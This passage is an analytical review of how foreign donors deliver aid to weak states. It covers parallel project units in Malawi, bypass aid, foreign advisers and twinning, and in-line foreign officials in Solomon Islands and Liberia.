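Donors have to answer to taxpayers or shareholders for how their money is spent, and a separate account lets an auditor follow each payment. After a 2013 corruption scandal in Malawi known as "Cashgate", Britain, Norway and the European Union stopped paying into the government's budget but went on funding projects. Donors also want to show what their own money achieved. Malawi's Local Development Fund was meant to be a common pool that the government could spend on its own priorities. Its three foreign funders (the World Bank, the African Development Bank and the German development bank KfW) supplied about $126 million from 2009 to 2014, or 62 percent of its income. But each limited its money to particular parts of the fund and used it for much the same kinds of work it had paid for in earlier projects.

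The unit gave only partial protection against political interference. Officials told Chasukwa and Banik that ministers had steered projects to their own constituencies, sometimes through temporary appointees who were less able to resist. The government had borrowed about $17 million from the African Development Bank and the World Bank to build rural growth centres, and politicians manipulated the criteria for choosing the districts. The African Development Bank raised no objection, possibly to avoid endangering the loan agreement. Interviews can't establish how much more money would have been misdirected inside an ordinary ministry, so the unit may still have been the safer choice.

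Speed is another common reason for creating a project unit, but a new unit has to recruit people and learn the donor's rules before it can build anything. In a lesson from the *Western Regional Road Corridor Investment Program*, the Asian Development Bank's evaluators recommend using an existing unit where possible, or otherwise setting one up as early as possible, and they see several benefits in using existing government units. However, they are judging whether the project succeeds, and a road can open on time even if the transport ministry hasn't learned how to build one.

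Malaysia offers a more direct comparison because its government built schools in two ways under the same 2001–2005 national plan. The education ministry managed some projects alone, and a World Bank unit integrated into the government managed others. Aris (2010), in *Risk management in public expenditure management and service delivery in Malaysia*, used interviews, documents and observation to compare how the two handled money. The World Bank's approach controlled financial risks better, which Aris attributes to regular project management reports, better procurement procedures and high-quality staff in the unit.

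The last of these explanations makes the result hard to interpret, because the better staff and the better procedures came together and the comparison cannot separate their effects. If the staff produced the better results, the ministry might have done equally well with the same people under its ordinary rules. If the reports and procurement procedures made the difference, the ministry could copy them without creating a unit. The comparison also covers a country with a far stronger civil service than a fragile state has. Aris and Hubbard (2015), in *Can Donor PIUs Support Country Systems?*, add that country systems can contain conflicts, so a donor that wants to support them may have to choose between parts of the same government.

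### How weak systems stay weak

Each donor's decision to avoid a weak ministry may be sensible, but the ministry then gets no practice managing the money and looks just as risky to the next donor. Devpolicy (2016) lists weaker state capacity among the possible unintended effects of bypassing government, along with harm to the local economy and to democratisation.

The illustrative model of lost practice shows how bypassing a weak ministry can keep it weak. A ministry's capacity K gains L·p·(1 − K) and loses d·K each year, where p is the share of tasks its staff take part in. Suppose donors leave all the work to a ministry whose K is at least 0.5, and only a fifth of it to a weaker one. With L at 0.3 and d at 0.1, a ministry that starts at 0.55 rises towards 0.75, while one that starts only slightly lower, at 0.45, sinks towards 0.375.

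The result changes if donors hand over work in proportion to what the staff can already do, so that p equals K. Capacity then settles where

L·K·(1 − K) = d·K, so K = 1 − d/L = 0.67

In this version, both ministries eventually build capacity. No ministry that starts with any capacity is trapped, but progress from a low base is slow. A ministry that starts at a capacity of 0.05 needs about nineteen years to reach 0.5. The vicious circle therefore depends on donors using a pass mark, or at least on their trust rising too slowly as a ministry improves.

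KfW's projects under Malawi's fund went to urban councils that won a competition, in which they had to prove they had the technical and financial capacity to finish on time. The constitutional formula for sharing money among councils did not apply. An official in the local government ministry said that councils already performing well were improving while struggling councils still struggled. Chasukwa and Banik see this as part of a wider pattern in which bypassing government leaves weak institutions weak and makes strong ones stronger. But this is one official's impression, and well-run councils might have improved more than others under any formula. The study is good evidence about who controlled the money and who did the work. It has no comparison group of councils or ministries that donors did not bypass, so it can't show how much capacity the government lost.

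### Which donors go around governments

Bypass aid is aid that donors deliver through NGOs, contractors or international agencies instead of the recipient government. Dietrich (2016), in *Donor Political Economies and the Pursuit of Aid Effectiveness*, reports that rich countries sent more than 30 percent of their bilateral aid this way in 2007, or about $41 billion. The share varied widely between donors. In 2009 it was nearly 70 percent for Finland and over 30 percent for the United States, but less than 8 percent for France and South Korea.

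Dietrich argues that donors do abroad what they do at home. Governments that buy many public services from private suppliers treat a recipient country's ministry as one possible supplier among several, and go elsewhere if it looks corrupt or incompetent. Governments that provide services themselves are more inclined to keep working with the ministry and supervise it. Dietrich puts the English-speaking and Scandinavian donors in the first group, where domestic outsourcing averaged 9 to 10 percent of GDP. In the second group, which includes France, Germany and Japan, it was below 5 percent. A Japanese official explained that civil servants had led Japan's growth after the Second World War, and that developing countries needed the same ability to plan.

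The quality of the recipient's government also affects how donors deliver aid. In Sudan, which scored 0.86 on a governance scale from 0 to 5, every donor except Greece sent more than half its aid around the government. In Cape Verde, which scored 2.98, donors sent only a small part of their aid that way. Donors' habits make the most difference where governance is poor, because nearly all donors are willing to work with a capable government. Dietrich tested this argument with data on 23 donors from 2005 to 2011 and a survey of senior aid officials, and both supported it.

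The theory is plausible, and Dietrich traces one way it could work. A 1993 American law made every federal agency measure its performance against targets. According to Dietrich, this shifted resources away from in-house work at USAID, which then hired contractors to replace the skills it had lost. This suggests that donors can lose capacity through substitution too. But countries with large private service sectors differ from France and Japan in many other ways, including their laws, their colonial histories and the strength of their NGOs, and statistical controls can remove only some of these differences. The best test would follow the same donor before and after it changed how it ran services at home. Scandinavian governments began making that change in the 1990s, but the OECD, which collects aid data, did not start recording delivery channels until 2004.

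Stephen Knack's work gives a more favourable picture of donors. In *Building or Bypassing Recipient Country Systems*, Knack (2014) found that, from 2005 to 2010, donors used country systems more where those systems were better. In the working-paper version, Knack (2013) reports that the relationship held even when he looked only at changes over time within each donor-recipient pair. This rules out explanations based on fixed differences between countries, such as France's colonial ties. Knack also tried to correct for the possibility that donors' use of a system had improved it. Of the studies discussed here, his offers the strongest evidence that better systems cause donors to use them more.

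Knack's and Dietrich's findings conflict less than they first appear to. Knack also found that the quality of a country's systems explained only a small part of how much donors used them, and that donors differed considerably, so Dietrich's explanation could account for much of the remaining variation. The two also measured different things. Dietrich counts aid as government-to-government if the recipient government is an implementing partner, so money that a parallel unit spends under a donor's rules could count as aid through the government. France's low bypass figure therefore doesn't show that French aid follows the recipient's procurement law.

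Knack concludes that donors have changed some practices in ways that build capacity. That goes further than his test, which measures whether the quality of a government's systems affects how much donors use them, not whether that use later improves quality. His main finding is also half of a possible vicious circle. If donors favor good systems and avoid bad ones, the governments that most need practice will get the least, and their systems may stay weak. Whether they can escape depends on how soon donors respond to small improvements. With a weak link between quality and use, a finance ministry that reforms can expect little extra aid through its systems.

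Knack and Eubank (2009), in *Aid and Trust in Country Systems*, found that donors relied more on a government's systems when they supplied a larger share of its aid and when their own voters were more supportive of aid. The first result fits the model of donors hiring officials, since a large donor receives more of the benefit when a ministry improves.

### The Paris target and donor practice since

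In the 2005 Paris Declaration, donors and recipient governments agreed to use country systems more and to cut the number of parallel implementation units by two-thirds by 2010. They missed that target. The OECD's final survey, quoted in beSpacific's *IMF*, found that they had met only one of 13 targets worldwide but had made considerable progress on many of the others. OECD's *Aid Effectiveness 2011* (2011) judged that recipient governments had gone further than donors in keeping their commitments.

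Malawi's government itself tried to enforce the policy. It counted more than 48 parallel units in 2009, banned new ones and aimed to have 27 left by 2011. In 2015 there were still 33, and some donors were requiring a new parallel unit as a condition of their aid. Five of the 33 belonged to the World Bank and one to the African Development Bank, both of which were also paying into the fund the government had created to end such arrangements.

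Donors had some grounds for hesitating to use country systems. In *Localising aid*, Glennie, Ali and colleagues (2012) observed that the evidence that using these systems strengthens them was often poorly set out, and that the Paris approach might not suit fragile states. USAID, which funded the research, had promised to raise the share of its aid going directly to local organizations from 11 percent in 2011 to 30 percent by 2015. Local NGOs and firms counted towards that goal, so USAID could in principle have reached it without sending any more money through a ministry.

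By 2019, Chasukwa and Banik saw donors in sub-Saharan Africa moving back from budget support to projects. They also complained that assessments of aid quality paid little or no attention to project units, which makes it hard to say whether there are more or fewer of them now. The largest change since then has come from the United States. Collinson (2026), in *Same Debates, More Countries*, describes the upheaval in American development policy over the previous 20 months as unprecedented. The upheaval includes the shift Terry reports towards giving money directly to governments.

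Money given "directly" can still go through a separate unit with its own accountant and rules, so the ministries that receive it may not get much practice. The shift also does not fit easily with Dietrich's theory, which predicts that a country that outsources so much at home will keep bypassing badly governed states. But Dietrich limits the theory to donors for whom economic development is a major objective, so it would not cover an American government that gives aid mainly for other reasons.

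## Foreign advisers: do they train civil servants or replace them?

A ministry that controls its own budget may still need foreigners to help spend it. Usually a donor sends an adviser to work beside a counterpart, the local official who is meant to eventually take over. Grevstad and Hauglin (1995), in *Technical Cooperation in Transition*, trace this arrangement to decolonization, when donors expected trained counterparts to gradually replace all the foreign experts. They conclude that the strategy failed and that most African countries in the early 1990s still depended on foreigners for core administrative work.

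By then, according to Grevstad and Hauglin, donors were spending around $20 billion a year on technical assistance worldwide. This total included scholarships, training courses and research as well as advisers. The often-quoted estimate that technical assistance makes up a quarter of official aid is a fifty-year average from a 2011 publication, so it is a poor guide to spending today. More recent totals calculated the same way are hard to find.

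### Why advisers end up doing the work

Suppose a finance minister wants a spending report every month. An adviser can write each report in two days, or spend five days coaching a civil servant through it. After six coached reports, the civil servant can write them alone. Over a one-year contract, coaching takes 30 days of the adviser's time, while writing all twelve reports takes 24. Over two years, coaching still takes 30 days, but writing every report takes 48. An adviser on a short contract therefore saves time by writing the reports, even though the ministry would be better off with a trained civil servant.

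In real ministries, advisers have further reasons not to teach. The counterpart may be away, too junior to decide anything, or busy with other jobs, and the first reports the counterpart writes with coaching will probably be late. Donors make this worse because, according to Lucas, they tend to recruit advisers for technical knowledge rather than teaching ability, give them little time to share what they know, and judge them on technical results.

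Forss, Carlsen and colleagues (1988), in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Technical Assistance Personnel*, studied 55 projects in Kenya, Tanzania and Zambia, where the Nordic countries were paying for about 900 experts. They estimated that 65 percent of the experts in these projects mainly carried out the work, 17 percent controlled it for the aid agencies, 11 percent were trainers, and 7 percent were building institutions. Job descriptions emphasized a project's operational goals, which the experts usually met, but were vague about training. Fewer than a third of the projects had an effective system for developing local staff.

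In more than half of the cases, qualified local people were available, though perhaps not on government terms. This weakens the defence that no local person could do the job, but it doesn't show that a ministry could have afforded to hire these people. In 56 percent of cases, the donor's side (aid agencies, their consultants or experts already on the project) had identified the need for an expert.

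These figures are the evaluators' own classifications, and the study did not test what counterparts could do after the experts left. The three countries were also more stable than most fragile states, which probably have fewer qualified people to hire.

### Berg's criticism and UNDP's later view

In *Rethinking Technical Cooperation*, which UNDP published in 1993, the economist Elliot Berg made the best-known case against pairing foreign experts with local counterparts. According to Grevstad and Hauglin's summary, Berg thought the pairing itself was unsuited to building capacity, so better planning would not be enough to fix it. He also wanted donors to admit that many so-called advisers were really filling gaps in the staff.

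Berg also blamed the way donors supply advisers. Suppose an adviser costs a donor $150,000 a year, and the ministry values the help at $20,000. The ministry will accept the adviser if he is free and the donor offers nothing else instead. With $150,000 in its own budget, it might hire several national accountants. Berg argued that because ministries do not see the price or choose the supplier, they treat advisers as an extra and feel little commitment to the project. He added that poor working conditions led civil servants to quit or take private work on the side, which makes counterparts hard to train.

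UNDP moved towards giving governments more choice. UN News' *Technical cooperation must be reformed, says head of UN development agency* (2001) reported that its head, Mark Malloch Brown, wanted recipients to decide what expertise they received and where it came from. By 2012, according to Lucas, UNDP was warning of "capacity substitution" and had concluded that even projects designed to pass on knowledge usually failed to build the expected capacity. Interpeace's *The Overall Record of Technical Assistance for Institutional and Governance Reform* (2015) concludes that evaluations show technical assistance has, at best, a limited effect on how well governments function. These judgments concern the overall record, and some programmes may have done much better.

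### Five programmes with good results

For their Danish Institute for International Studies report, *Capacity Development of Central State Institutions in Fragile Situations*, Petersen and Engberg-Pedersen (2013) reviewed five programmes that other researchers and evaluators had documented as successes. They judged success mainly by an institution's output, such as school places or tax revenue. A programme can succeed by this measure without making the ministry's own staff more capable.

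| Programme | What it did differently | Main results | Evidence about local staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan's education ministry, from 2002 | Planners from a UNESCO institute coached officials while they wrote national plans; Denmark gave flexible budget support | Enrolment rose from 1 million in 2001 to 7 million in 2009 | Officials did more of the second plan, but the ministry still relied on donor-paid advisers |
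| Rwanda's tax authority, from 1997 | Britain supported a new agency with new staff and good pay, and let its managers set priorities | Revenue rose from 9 percent of GDP in 1998 to 13 percent in 2003 | Managers came to need fewer long-term advisers |
| Sierra Leone's police, from 1999 | A British officer ran the force until 2003 | The public found the police more visible and credible | The senior managers he had worked with stayed on under a national successor |
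| Liberia's senior professionals, from 2006 | The government put experienced Liberians from home and abroad into key posts | Public revenue more than doubled in two years | Evaluators found very little transfer of skills |
| South Sudan's "twins", from 2011 | Neighbouring governments lent 199 civil servants for two years each | New plans, policies and office procedures | Twins said they were learning, but services had improved little |

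Rwanda provides the best evidence that outsiders built capacity. Britain spent about £15 million there. At first, a foreigner served as commissioner of the revenue authority while it looked for a Rwandan to take over, and advisers held some management posts. Later the authority relied mostly on short visits by specialists, and it kept exceeding its revenue targets from 2001 on. If the advisers had done most of the work, revenue collection should have weakened as they left.

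Rwanda's recovery from war and genocide also helped, and even the later figure of around 15 percent of GDP only matched the prewar level. Educated exiles had also come home with skills that British advisers had not taught them. The authority found it harder to keep good staff once other employers began to offer better pay.

In Sierra Leone, the British officer Keith Biddle ran the police, had direct access to the president and could replace senior officers who resisted reform. An adviser could not have done that, so the case supports putting an outsider in charge, at least where the president wants one, more than it supports sending advisers. The new managers stayed in place after a change of government. But the country could not afford to maintain the reforms without aid, and many people still considered the police the most corrupt state institution.

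The Afghan case is weaker. The minister and advisers wrote nearly all of the first education plan. Several ministry departments contributed to the second, and its first draft was in Dari, a national language. This is a modest sign that officials had taken over some of the work. But one Danish adviser largely managed Denmark's programme, and a Danish evaluation found no evidence that the advisers' counterparts were becoming more capable. NGOs and construction firms also contributed to the growth in enrolment.

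Petersen and Engberg-Pedersen attribute the good results to committed leaders, flexible donors and trusting relationships. This is plausible, but they studied only successes. Some programmes that failed may have had equally committed leaders.

### Neighbours as teachers

The South Sudanese programme was the most deliberate attempt to replace consultants with better teachers. Civil servants from Ethiopia, Kenya and Uganda worked beside South Sudanese "twins" in ministries, hospitals and an air-traffic control tower. Their home governments kept paying their salaries, while Norway paid for management and allowances. This cost nearly $18 million over the first two years, or about $90,000 per officer.

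*Friends in need are friends indeed* (Felix da Costa, Haldrup and colleagues, 2013) draws on more than 100 interviews in Juba, the capital. Typically, a twin drafted a document and the officer suggested corrections. Twins regarded the officers as colleagues, and those who trusted their officers were more willing to admit weaknesses and make mistakes. One director-general said of an officer, "He has no means of transport and just comes on foot."

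Even so, some officers filled in for civil servants instead of training them. Many ministries did not understand the programme and asked for people to fill vacancies. By mid-2012, 83 percent of the officers had a twin or a group of twins, while most of the others worked as ordinary employees. Felix da Costa and colleagues thought teaching a group worked best, because the lessons could continue when one person was absent or found another job.

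In a mid-term review, 95 percent of twins said they were learning a lot, and 80 percent of officers said their twins' skills had improved. In Global Observatory's *Neighboring Africans Assist South Sudan With the Pains of Statebuilding* (2013), Angeth Acol de Dut, the undersecretary for public service, said the programme had largely addressed the lack of skills. All of these people had some stake in the programme's success, and Acol de Dut's ministry was running it.

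Officials from neighbouring countries probably teach better than consultants on short contracts, but it is hard to know how much of the difference is due to where they come from. The officials stayed for two years, came from similar government jobs and had coaching as their main task, while consultants typically worked alone on their own tasks. A fair comparison would need officials from Norway or Denmark sent on the same terms, and the study had no such group.

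Chiwara and Geoffrey (2020), in *End-line Evaluation for the Support to Public Administration Project*, offer rarer evidence because they visited after the second phase ended in July 2019. In Terekeka, staff were still training traditional birth attendants, as they had done with a Kenyan nurse. In Rumbek, a ministry was still using the filing system the officers had set up. But a state development plan the officers had begun there remained unfinished, and the twins said they could not complete it on their own.

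This difference makes sense because staff use a filing system every day and need little money to maintain it, while a state development plan comes up rarely and requires several skills at once. The programme had aimed to produce five strategic plans or frameworks and produced 53, so the count of plans made it look much more successful than the visit to Rumbek did.

Some other work stopped because the government had no money for operations, and trained staff left for NGOs. One hospital in Rumbek had gone from 14 doctors to one. The programme also operated during renewed fighting, and the evaluators had no final survey, so they could not say how common either outcome was. But their consultations with 75 people suggest that good coaching can't make up for a government that fails to fund the work or keep its trained staff.

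### Returning nationals

Liberia's programmes recruited about a hundred professionals for its senior service, along with Liberians returning from abroad for specific jobs. These recruits knew the country's politics, and some were willing to challenge vested interests. They also achieved a lot, although revenue grew from a very low base, under a new government just after a war.

Returning nationals may not be bad teachers, even though the evaluators found that they passed on little skill. Many had demanding posts of their own, and the programmes did not properly monitor their performance. But civil servants resented being paid less than the returnees for working on similar terms, and some refused to cooperate. Petersen and Engberg-Pedersen suggest that a pay gap can cause more resentment when the better-paid person comes from a similar background. Lucas cites research that found resentment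 in every programme using people from the diaspora.

Returning nationals have an advantage over foreigners because they can stay. A Liberian economist who moves from a donor-funded post to a permanent one becomes part of the state's own capacity, even without teaching anyone. This works only if the government can eventually pay a salary the economist will accept.

### Changing the adviser's job

Berg proposed four alternatives to pairing a foreign expert with a local counterpart. Donors could openly use outsiders to fill gaps, make more use of local consultants, send experts on short coaching visits, or pair whole institutions with each other. He would allow gap-filling only if the outsider took a regular post in the administration, with an agreed timetable for replacement and a government training programme. Coaching visits have the advantage that staff must do the work themselves between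 visits. Rwanda's tax authority moved towards this approach, but it already had managers who knew what help they wanted.

Pairing institutions, also called twinning, gives a ministry access to more skills than one adviser has. For example, a tax office could ask a foreign tax office for an auditor one month and a computer specialist the next. But Grevstad and Hauglin warn that twinning ties the ministry to a single supplier, which may have its own reasons to keep the relationship going. NORAD, Norway's aid agency, lists further complaints, including communication barriers and reforms that come from the supplier.

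Pooled funds could stop donors from each sending an adviser with different instructions. In the New Deal, an agreement on aid to fragile states, donors promised to use pooled funds more. But Rwanda and Sierra Leone each had one dominant donor, which could respond quickly because it had few others to consult. A pool would need one manager with similar freedom, and donors to Malawi's Local Development Fund were unwilling to give up that much control.

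Government control over hiring addresses Berg's complaint more directly. Afghanistan's education ministry reviewed its advisers in 2008 and ended many of their contracts, which a ministry can't easily do when donors hold the contracts. Government control can also bring favouritism. Liberia's president appointed many of the professionals directly, and several people told the evaluators that politics and personal connections had influenced the selection.

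Paying for results could make substitution worse if the result is a document. A firm that earns $100,000 for a budget report will get its best people to write it. A better contract might pay $60,000 for the report and hold back $40,000 until the ministry's staff have produced the next one alone. The firm would have a reason to teach, but it would bear the risk that an NGO hires the best of the staff it trains.

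## Foreign officials in government posts in Solomon Islands and Liberia

In Solomon Islands from 2003 and in Liberia from 2006, some foreigners could refuse to pay a fraudulent invoice rather than only advise against paying it. Solomon Islands took foreign officials into its own civil service, where they ran offices and supervised staff. Liberia left its managers in place but required a foreign controller to sign alongside them.

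### A mission under Solomon Islands law

Solomon Islands had only five university graduates when it became independent from Britain in 1978. Violence between militias from two of its islands began around 1998 and turned into general crime. By 2003 the government was insolvent, the cabinet had sent most civil servants home, and the auditor general's staff had fallen from 29 to 3.

The prime minister of Solomon Islands asked for outside help several times before Australia agreed in April 2003. In July the Regional Assistance Mission to Solomon Islands (RAMSI) landed with soldiers and police, and 17 finance advisers followed in August. Fifteen Pacific countries took part, but Australia provided about 90 percent of the staff.

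The mission's legal basis was a Solomon Islands law, the Facilitation of International Assistance Act, which parliament passed unanimously. The government kept its executive, legislative and judicial authority, and the mission could not have continued in the same form if parliament had repealed the act. The in-line officials legally worked for the Solomon Islands government, although Matanock counts the arrangement as full delegation.

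An October 2006 inventory reproduced by Baser lists 234 police and 130 civilians in the mission. Of the civilians, 88 were advisers and 13 were in-line officials in established government posts. The other 29 held temporary posts with similar powers. Nearly all of them were lawyers and judges, whom the courts needed for trials arising from the violence.

Foreigners served as under-secretary of finance, accountant-general and deputy commissioner of inland revenue. They also worked as judges, magistrates, prosecutors and public defenders, and an Australian ran the prisons. The 42 in-line and temporary posts were about one for every 300 posts in the public service, so by 2006 foreigners did only a small part of the government's work. But an accountant-general controls what a government pays, and a few senior posts can be enough to control its finances.

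### In-line officials and advisers compared

Baser compared the two kinds of post using interviews, earlier research and professional experience. The main points are informed judgments that nobody has tested systematically.

| | In-line official | Adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A local superior, who may be unable or unwilling to give guidance | Often unclear, and the ministry may feel it has little control |
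| Time for teaching | Little, because daily work comes first | More, if the ministry agrees that teaching matters |
| Where the post fits best | A vital job that no national can fill, or an office with a history of corruption and political interference | A government that knows what it wants to change and needs help doing it |
| Main danger | The foreigner takes over and pushes nationals aside | The local reformers who supported the adviser leave or lose interest |

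The auditor general, a Solomon Islander, favoured in-line posts because the foreigners in them belonged to the organization and served it. Some advisers, by contrast, felt so little connection to their ministries that they didn't tell local colleagues when they were going on holiday. But some permanent secretaries worried about the power of senior in-line foreigners, and said that nationals had sometimes lost interest in work that foreigners had taken over.

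An in-line foreigner can also refuse improper payments that a national may not be able to refuse. Most social and economic relations in Solomon Islands rest on obligations to *wontok*, people who share one's language, so a local accountant-general might have to say no to relatives. The IMF also had more confidence in the country's finances with a foreigner in charge of payments. The ability to refuse ends when the foreigner leaves, unless politicians stop asking for such payments or the next official has enough protection to turn them down.

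Australia had its own reasons for wanting its officials in the posts. According to Baser, the contributing governments put serving officials in them to shape the reform of the Solomon Islands government. Money spent on Australian staff was also easier to track than money given to a weak treasury.

Most foreign officials had orders to train a replacement as well as do the job, but very few had a counterpart to train. One permanent secretary called the promise to provide counterparts "one of the biggest lies". About a fifth of public service posts were vacant. Most foreign officials stayed for less than two years, so one who stayed for 18 months and spent the first six learning the job would have had about a year to train someone.

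Solomon Islands' central bank used foreigners on its own terms. It decided what they would do, set their departure dates and for years spent half of its operating budget on training its own staff. It kept working through the violence. However, Fukuyama thinks a central bank is among the easiest institutions to build, and few of the country's ministries could have afforded to train people on that scale.

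### Better finances at a high price

Government revenue had more than tripled by the time of Baser's study. Hayward-Jones reports in *Australia's costly investment in Solomon Islands* that the economy grew by over 80 percent in real terms in the ten years after the mission arrived. Foreign officials tightened tax collection and imposed budget discipline. But peace alone would have brought back some trade and tax revenue, and much of the export growth came from logging at an unsustainable rate.

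Australia spent A$2.6 billion on the mission from 2003 to 2013, in 2013 prices, or about A$520 a year for each of the country's 500,000 people. Law and justice, mostly policing, took 83 percent of it. Economic governance, which included the finance posts, cost A$223 million, less than a tenth of the total, so the total is a poor guide to the cost of placing foreign officials in a treasury.

Hayward-Jones accepts that the finance ministry needed foreigners at first, as a buffer against members of parliament who interfered in its work. But she argues that putting them in front-line posts instead of advisory ones created a parallel bureaucracy, and that local finance officials did not learn to manage without them. High Australian salaries caused resentment, and other parts of the mission competed for the same skilled Solomon Islanders.

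I doubt that calling the same people advisers would have prevented this dependence. The finance ministry's Economic Reform Unit relied heavily on Australian advisers, and an early review criticised it for looking like a "Canberra-controlled implant". In 2012 another review found that the unit still depended on an unsustainable number of them. It concluded that the ministry's technical successes rested on "a very high ratio of international advisors to local staff" (quoted in Manning 2014, *Independent Review of DFAT's Solomon Islands Economic and Public Sector Governance Program*).

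Local opinion was divided. By 2006 politicians were complaining that the mission undermined national sovereignty, and the government wanted Solomon Islanders in the senior finance posts. It had tried localization in the 1980s and failed. But most of the permanent secretaries Baser's team interviewed expected to need foreign staff for many years, and one senior Solomon Islander said the mission had brought the confidence to invest in new schools and wharves.

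Other local critics blamed politicians more than foreigners. Joses Tuhanuku, a former member of parliament, said that little or nothing happened after the auditor general or ombudsman reported a problem. In 2010, none of the auditor general's reports reached parliament. Transform Aqorau, a prominent regional official, accused members of parliament of undermining the rule of law and giving themselves control over millions of dollars of public spending. If these critics are right, a well-trained national accountant-general would face much the same pressure the foreign one was there to resist.

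### Foreign staff after 2013

In July 2013 RAMSI became a police mission, and its civilian work moved into ordinary Australian aid. The police mission ended in 2017. The new governance programme had a budget of up to A$14 million a year, plus up to A$3 million that depended on performance. RAMSI had spent about A$33 million a year on economic governance and the rest of the civil service programme, so spending fell by around half. Australian planners still described the new programme as the first phase of an engagement of thirty years or more.

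Manning reviewed it a year later and found that the centre of government had improved much more than the rest. Public debt had fallen to about 12 percent of GDP by late 2013, and the treasury had new budget and payroll systems. But the government had balanced its budget partly by rationing cash and freezing hiring, which a foreign official can insist on without anyone else learning to plan. In two provinces, half or more of the government's divisions had missed their budgets by over 25 percent.

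Manning attributes part of this gap to political incentives. Voters expect their member of parliament, not a ministry, to provide services, and members have growing constituency funds to do so. Members therefore gain little from a better civil service. A foreigner in the treasury could make the accounts more accurate without changing those incentives. Manning does not blame the mission for the gap and doubts that anyone could have done much better.

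Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, has continued to pay for outside experts. DFAT's *Solomon Islands Justice and Governance Programs Evaluation* (2020) found that the justice and governance programmes both still relied on them. It reported that a growing number of Solomon Islanders had financial skills and that debt and customs were better managed, but called a decade of progress in the finance ministry "glacial". It advised choosing between in-line and advisory posts case by case. Small states will always lack some skills, and where everyone knows everyone, nationals may find it impossible to tell powerful people the truth.

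The justice programme has changed more. DFAT's *Australia Solomon Islands Partnership for Justice Mid-Term Review* (2025) describes a move away from relying mainly on advisers, after the programme's budget for July 2023 to December 2025 was cut from A$32 million to A$18.5 million. The programme now pays for short activities and for exchanges with public lawyers in Papua New Guinea and Fiji. Papua New Guinea's Public Solicitor's Office has paid for some exchanges itself, which suggests it finds them useful.

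Outside support for the prisons, which an Australian once ran, fell sharply after RAMSI, and the buildings are deteriorating rapidly. Their deterioration is weak evidence that the staff never learned their jobs, because even competent staff can't maintain buildings without money. But it shows how much the service had relied on the mission. The reviewers say that lasting benefits from the justice programme are "not assured" and recommend a larger budget, though they had consulted many people whose offices would receive some of that money.

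A current count of the government posts that foreigners hold or pay for is hard to find, and the older counts differ in scope. The inventory of October 2006 covered RAMSI and every other donor. Excluding the mission's police, it lists 239 people, including 20 in-line officials and 35 in temporary posts. The *Joint Review of Adviser Positions 2010*, by AusAID, the aid agency that DFAT later absorbed, left out RAMSI. It counted 24 long-term advisers in Australia's ordinary aid programme, 15 of them recruited abroad.

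In 2025 the justice programme still had some advisers inside government offices and others on short visits. It was also paying two Solomon Islanders at international rates. Foreigners in line positions have become much less prominent in Australia's reviews, but without a full count it is unclear how many remain, or how many national officials still depend on foreign pay.

In the 2010 review, officials in the infrastructure ministry also warned that advisers were drifting into in-line work, as Baser had described, so a fall in the number of in-line posts might not mean that foreigners were doing less of that work. In a different arrangement, the health ministry took over one adviser's contract so that the adviser answered to the ministry, although Australian budget support paid for the contract.

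### Two signatures in Liberia

Liberia's civil war ended in 2003, but corruption continued under the transitional government, alarming donors and lenders. The government agreed to let foreign controllers into the state companies that collected most of its revenue, which led to the Governance and Economic Management Assistance Program (GEMAP). *Final Evaluation of USAID GEMAP Activities* (Cohen, Mohan and colleagues, 2010) assesses the American-funded part, which began in 2006.

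Suppose the port authority wanted to pay $20,000 for a generator. Its staff prepared a voucher with proof that the generator had arrived, and a Liberian official certified the expense. The foreign controller then checked that the payment was in the budget and that the purchase had followed the rules. The authority could not pay without the controller's signature. Later, the controller compared the bank statement with the approved vouchers to catch altered or duplicate cheques.

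The controllers told Cohen and colleagues that the signature mattered less than the rules and manuals they wrote, but that they could not have introduced the rules without it. They cut petty cash and moved salaries from cash to bank accounts, which made it harder to keep invented employees on the payroll. Managing directors often fought the controllers, some of whom lost their jobs as a result. But the president, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, usually supported the programme, and several directors had to leave their posts.

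Foreign controllers had this co-signing power in the budget bureau and in four state enterprises: the ports, the main airport, the petroleum company and the forestry authority. The mines ministry was an exception. Cohen and colleagues write in their summary that officials considered requiring a second signature there and dropped the idea, but in the main text that officials introduced the requirement and soon ended it. The government thought a second signature unnecessary because several ministries negotiated mining contracts together and the mines ministry did not handle cash and cheques as the state enterprises did.

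Controllers transferred their signing authority to Liberians in September and October 2009. The table gives the findings from the following spring.

| Institution | While a foreigner could refuse payments | About six months after the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bureau | The first budget on time in decades | A second budget on time and no visible decline |
| Ports | Rules for purchases and payments | Accounts in order, but reports of corrupt purchasing and a flawed privatization |
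| Airport | Monthly accounts and a finance manual | Staff were following the manual, but the register of assets was unfinished |
| Petroleum company | Accounting software and budget checks | No major weakness, but the controls manual was unfinished |
| Forestry | New rules for logging concessions | Slow bank deposits and no trained successor for the head of purchasing |
| Mines ministry | No second signature, or only briefly | Auditors reportedly found unexplained spending and opaque concessions |

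The results are encouraging, but six months is a short time, and the contractor that had run the programme did much of the monitoring. Cohen and colleagues verified some of it themselves. Businesspeople also told them of no noticeable increase in corruption since the handover, although many had feared one.

The growth in revenue is weaker evidence that the second signature worked. Revenue rose by 37 percent in 2006, and tax revenue rose from about $140 million in 2007 to $190 million in 2009. But the 2006 increase was due in good part to a new system in which taxpayers paid through a bank and received a slip as proof, whereas the second signature was a control on spending. Liberia's recovery from war and its new government may also have helped raise revenue.

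The mines ministry is a rough comparison. Its foreign adviser could not block payments, but the government still cancelled five of 44 mining contracts after a review and renegotiated a large iron-ore agreement to remove a five-year tax holiday. Advice was apparently enough when ministers wanted a better deal. A controller might have caught the kind of unexplained spending that the auditors complained about, although the campaign group Global Witness, which publicized the complaint, gave no supporting evidence in its press release.

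Many Liberians objected to the loss of sovereignty. Cohen and colleagues treat this largely as a failure of publicity, but the objection had some substance, because an unelected transitional government had made the agreement. Johnson Sirleaf's public support gave the programme more legitimacy after her election. Some interviewees thought that any successor should be more of a Liberian project, managed by Liberians.

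### What a veto teaches

Under the Liberian system, nationals did the routine work and made the first decision on every payment. In Solomon Islands, someone working under a foreign accountant-general could process payments for years without making the final decision. Officials should therefore get more practice in using authority under a foreign veto than under a foreign superior, as long as they take their own signature seriously. But a manager who expects the foreigner to catch every bad voucher may sign them all and let the foreigner take the blame for refusing.

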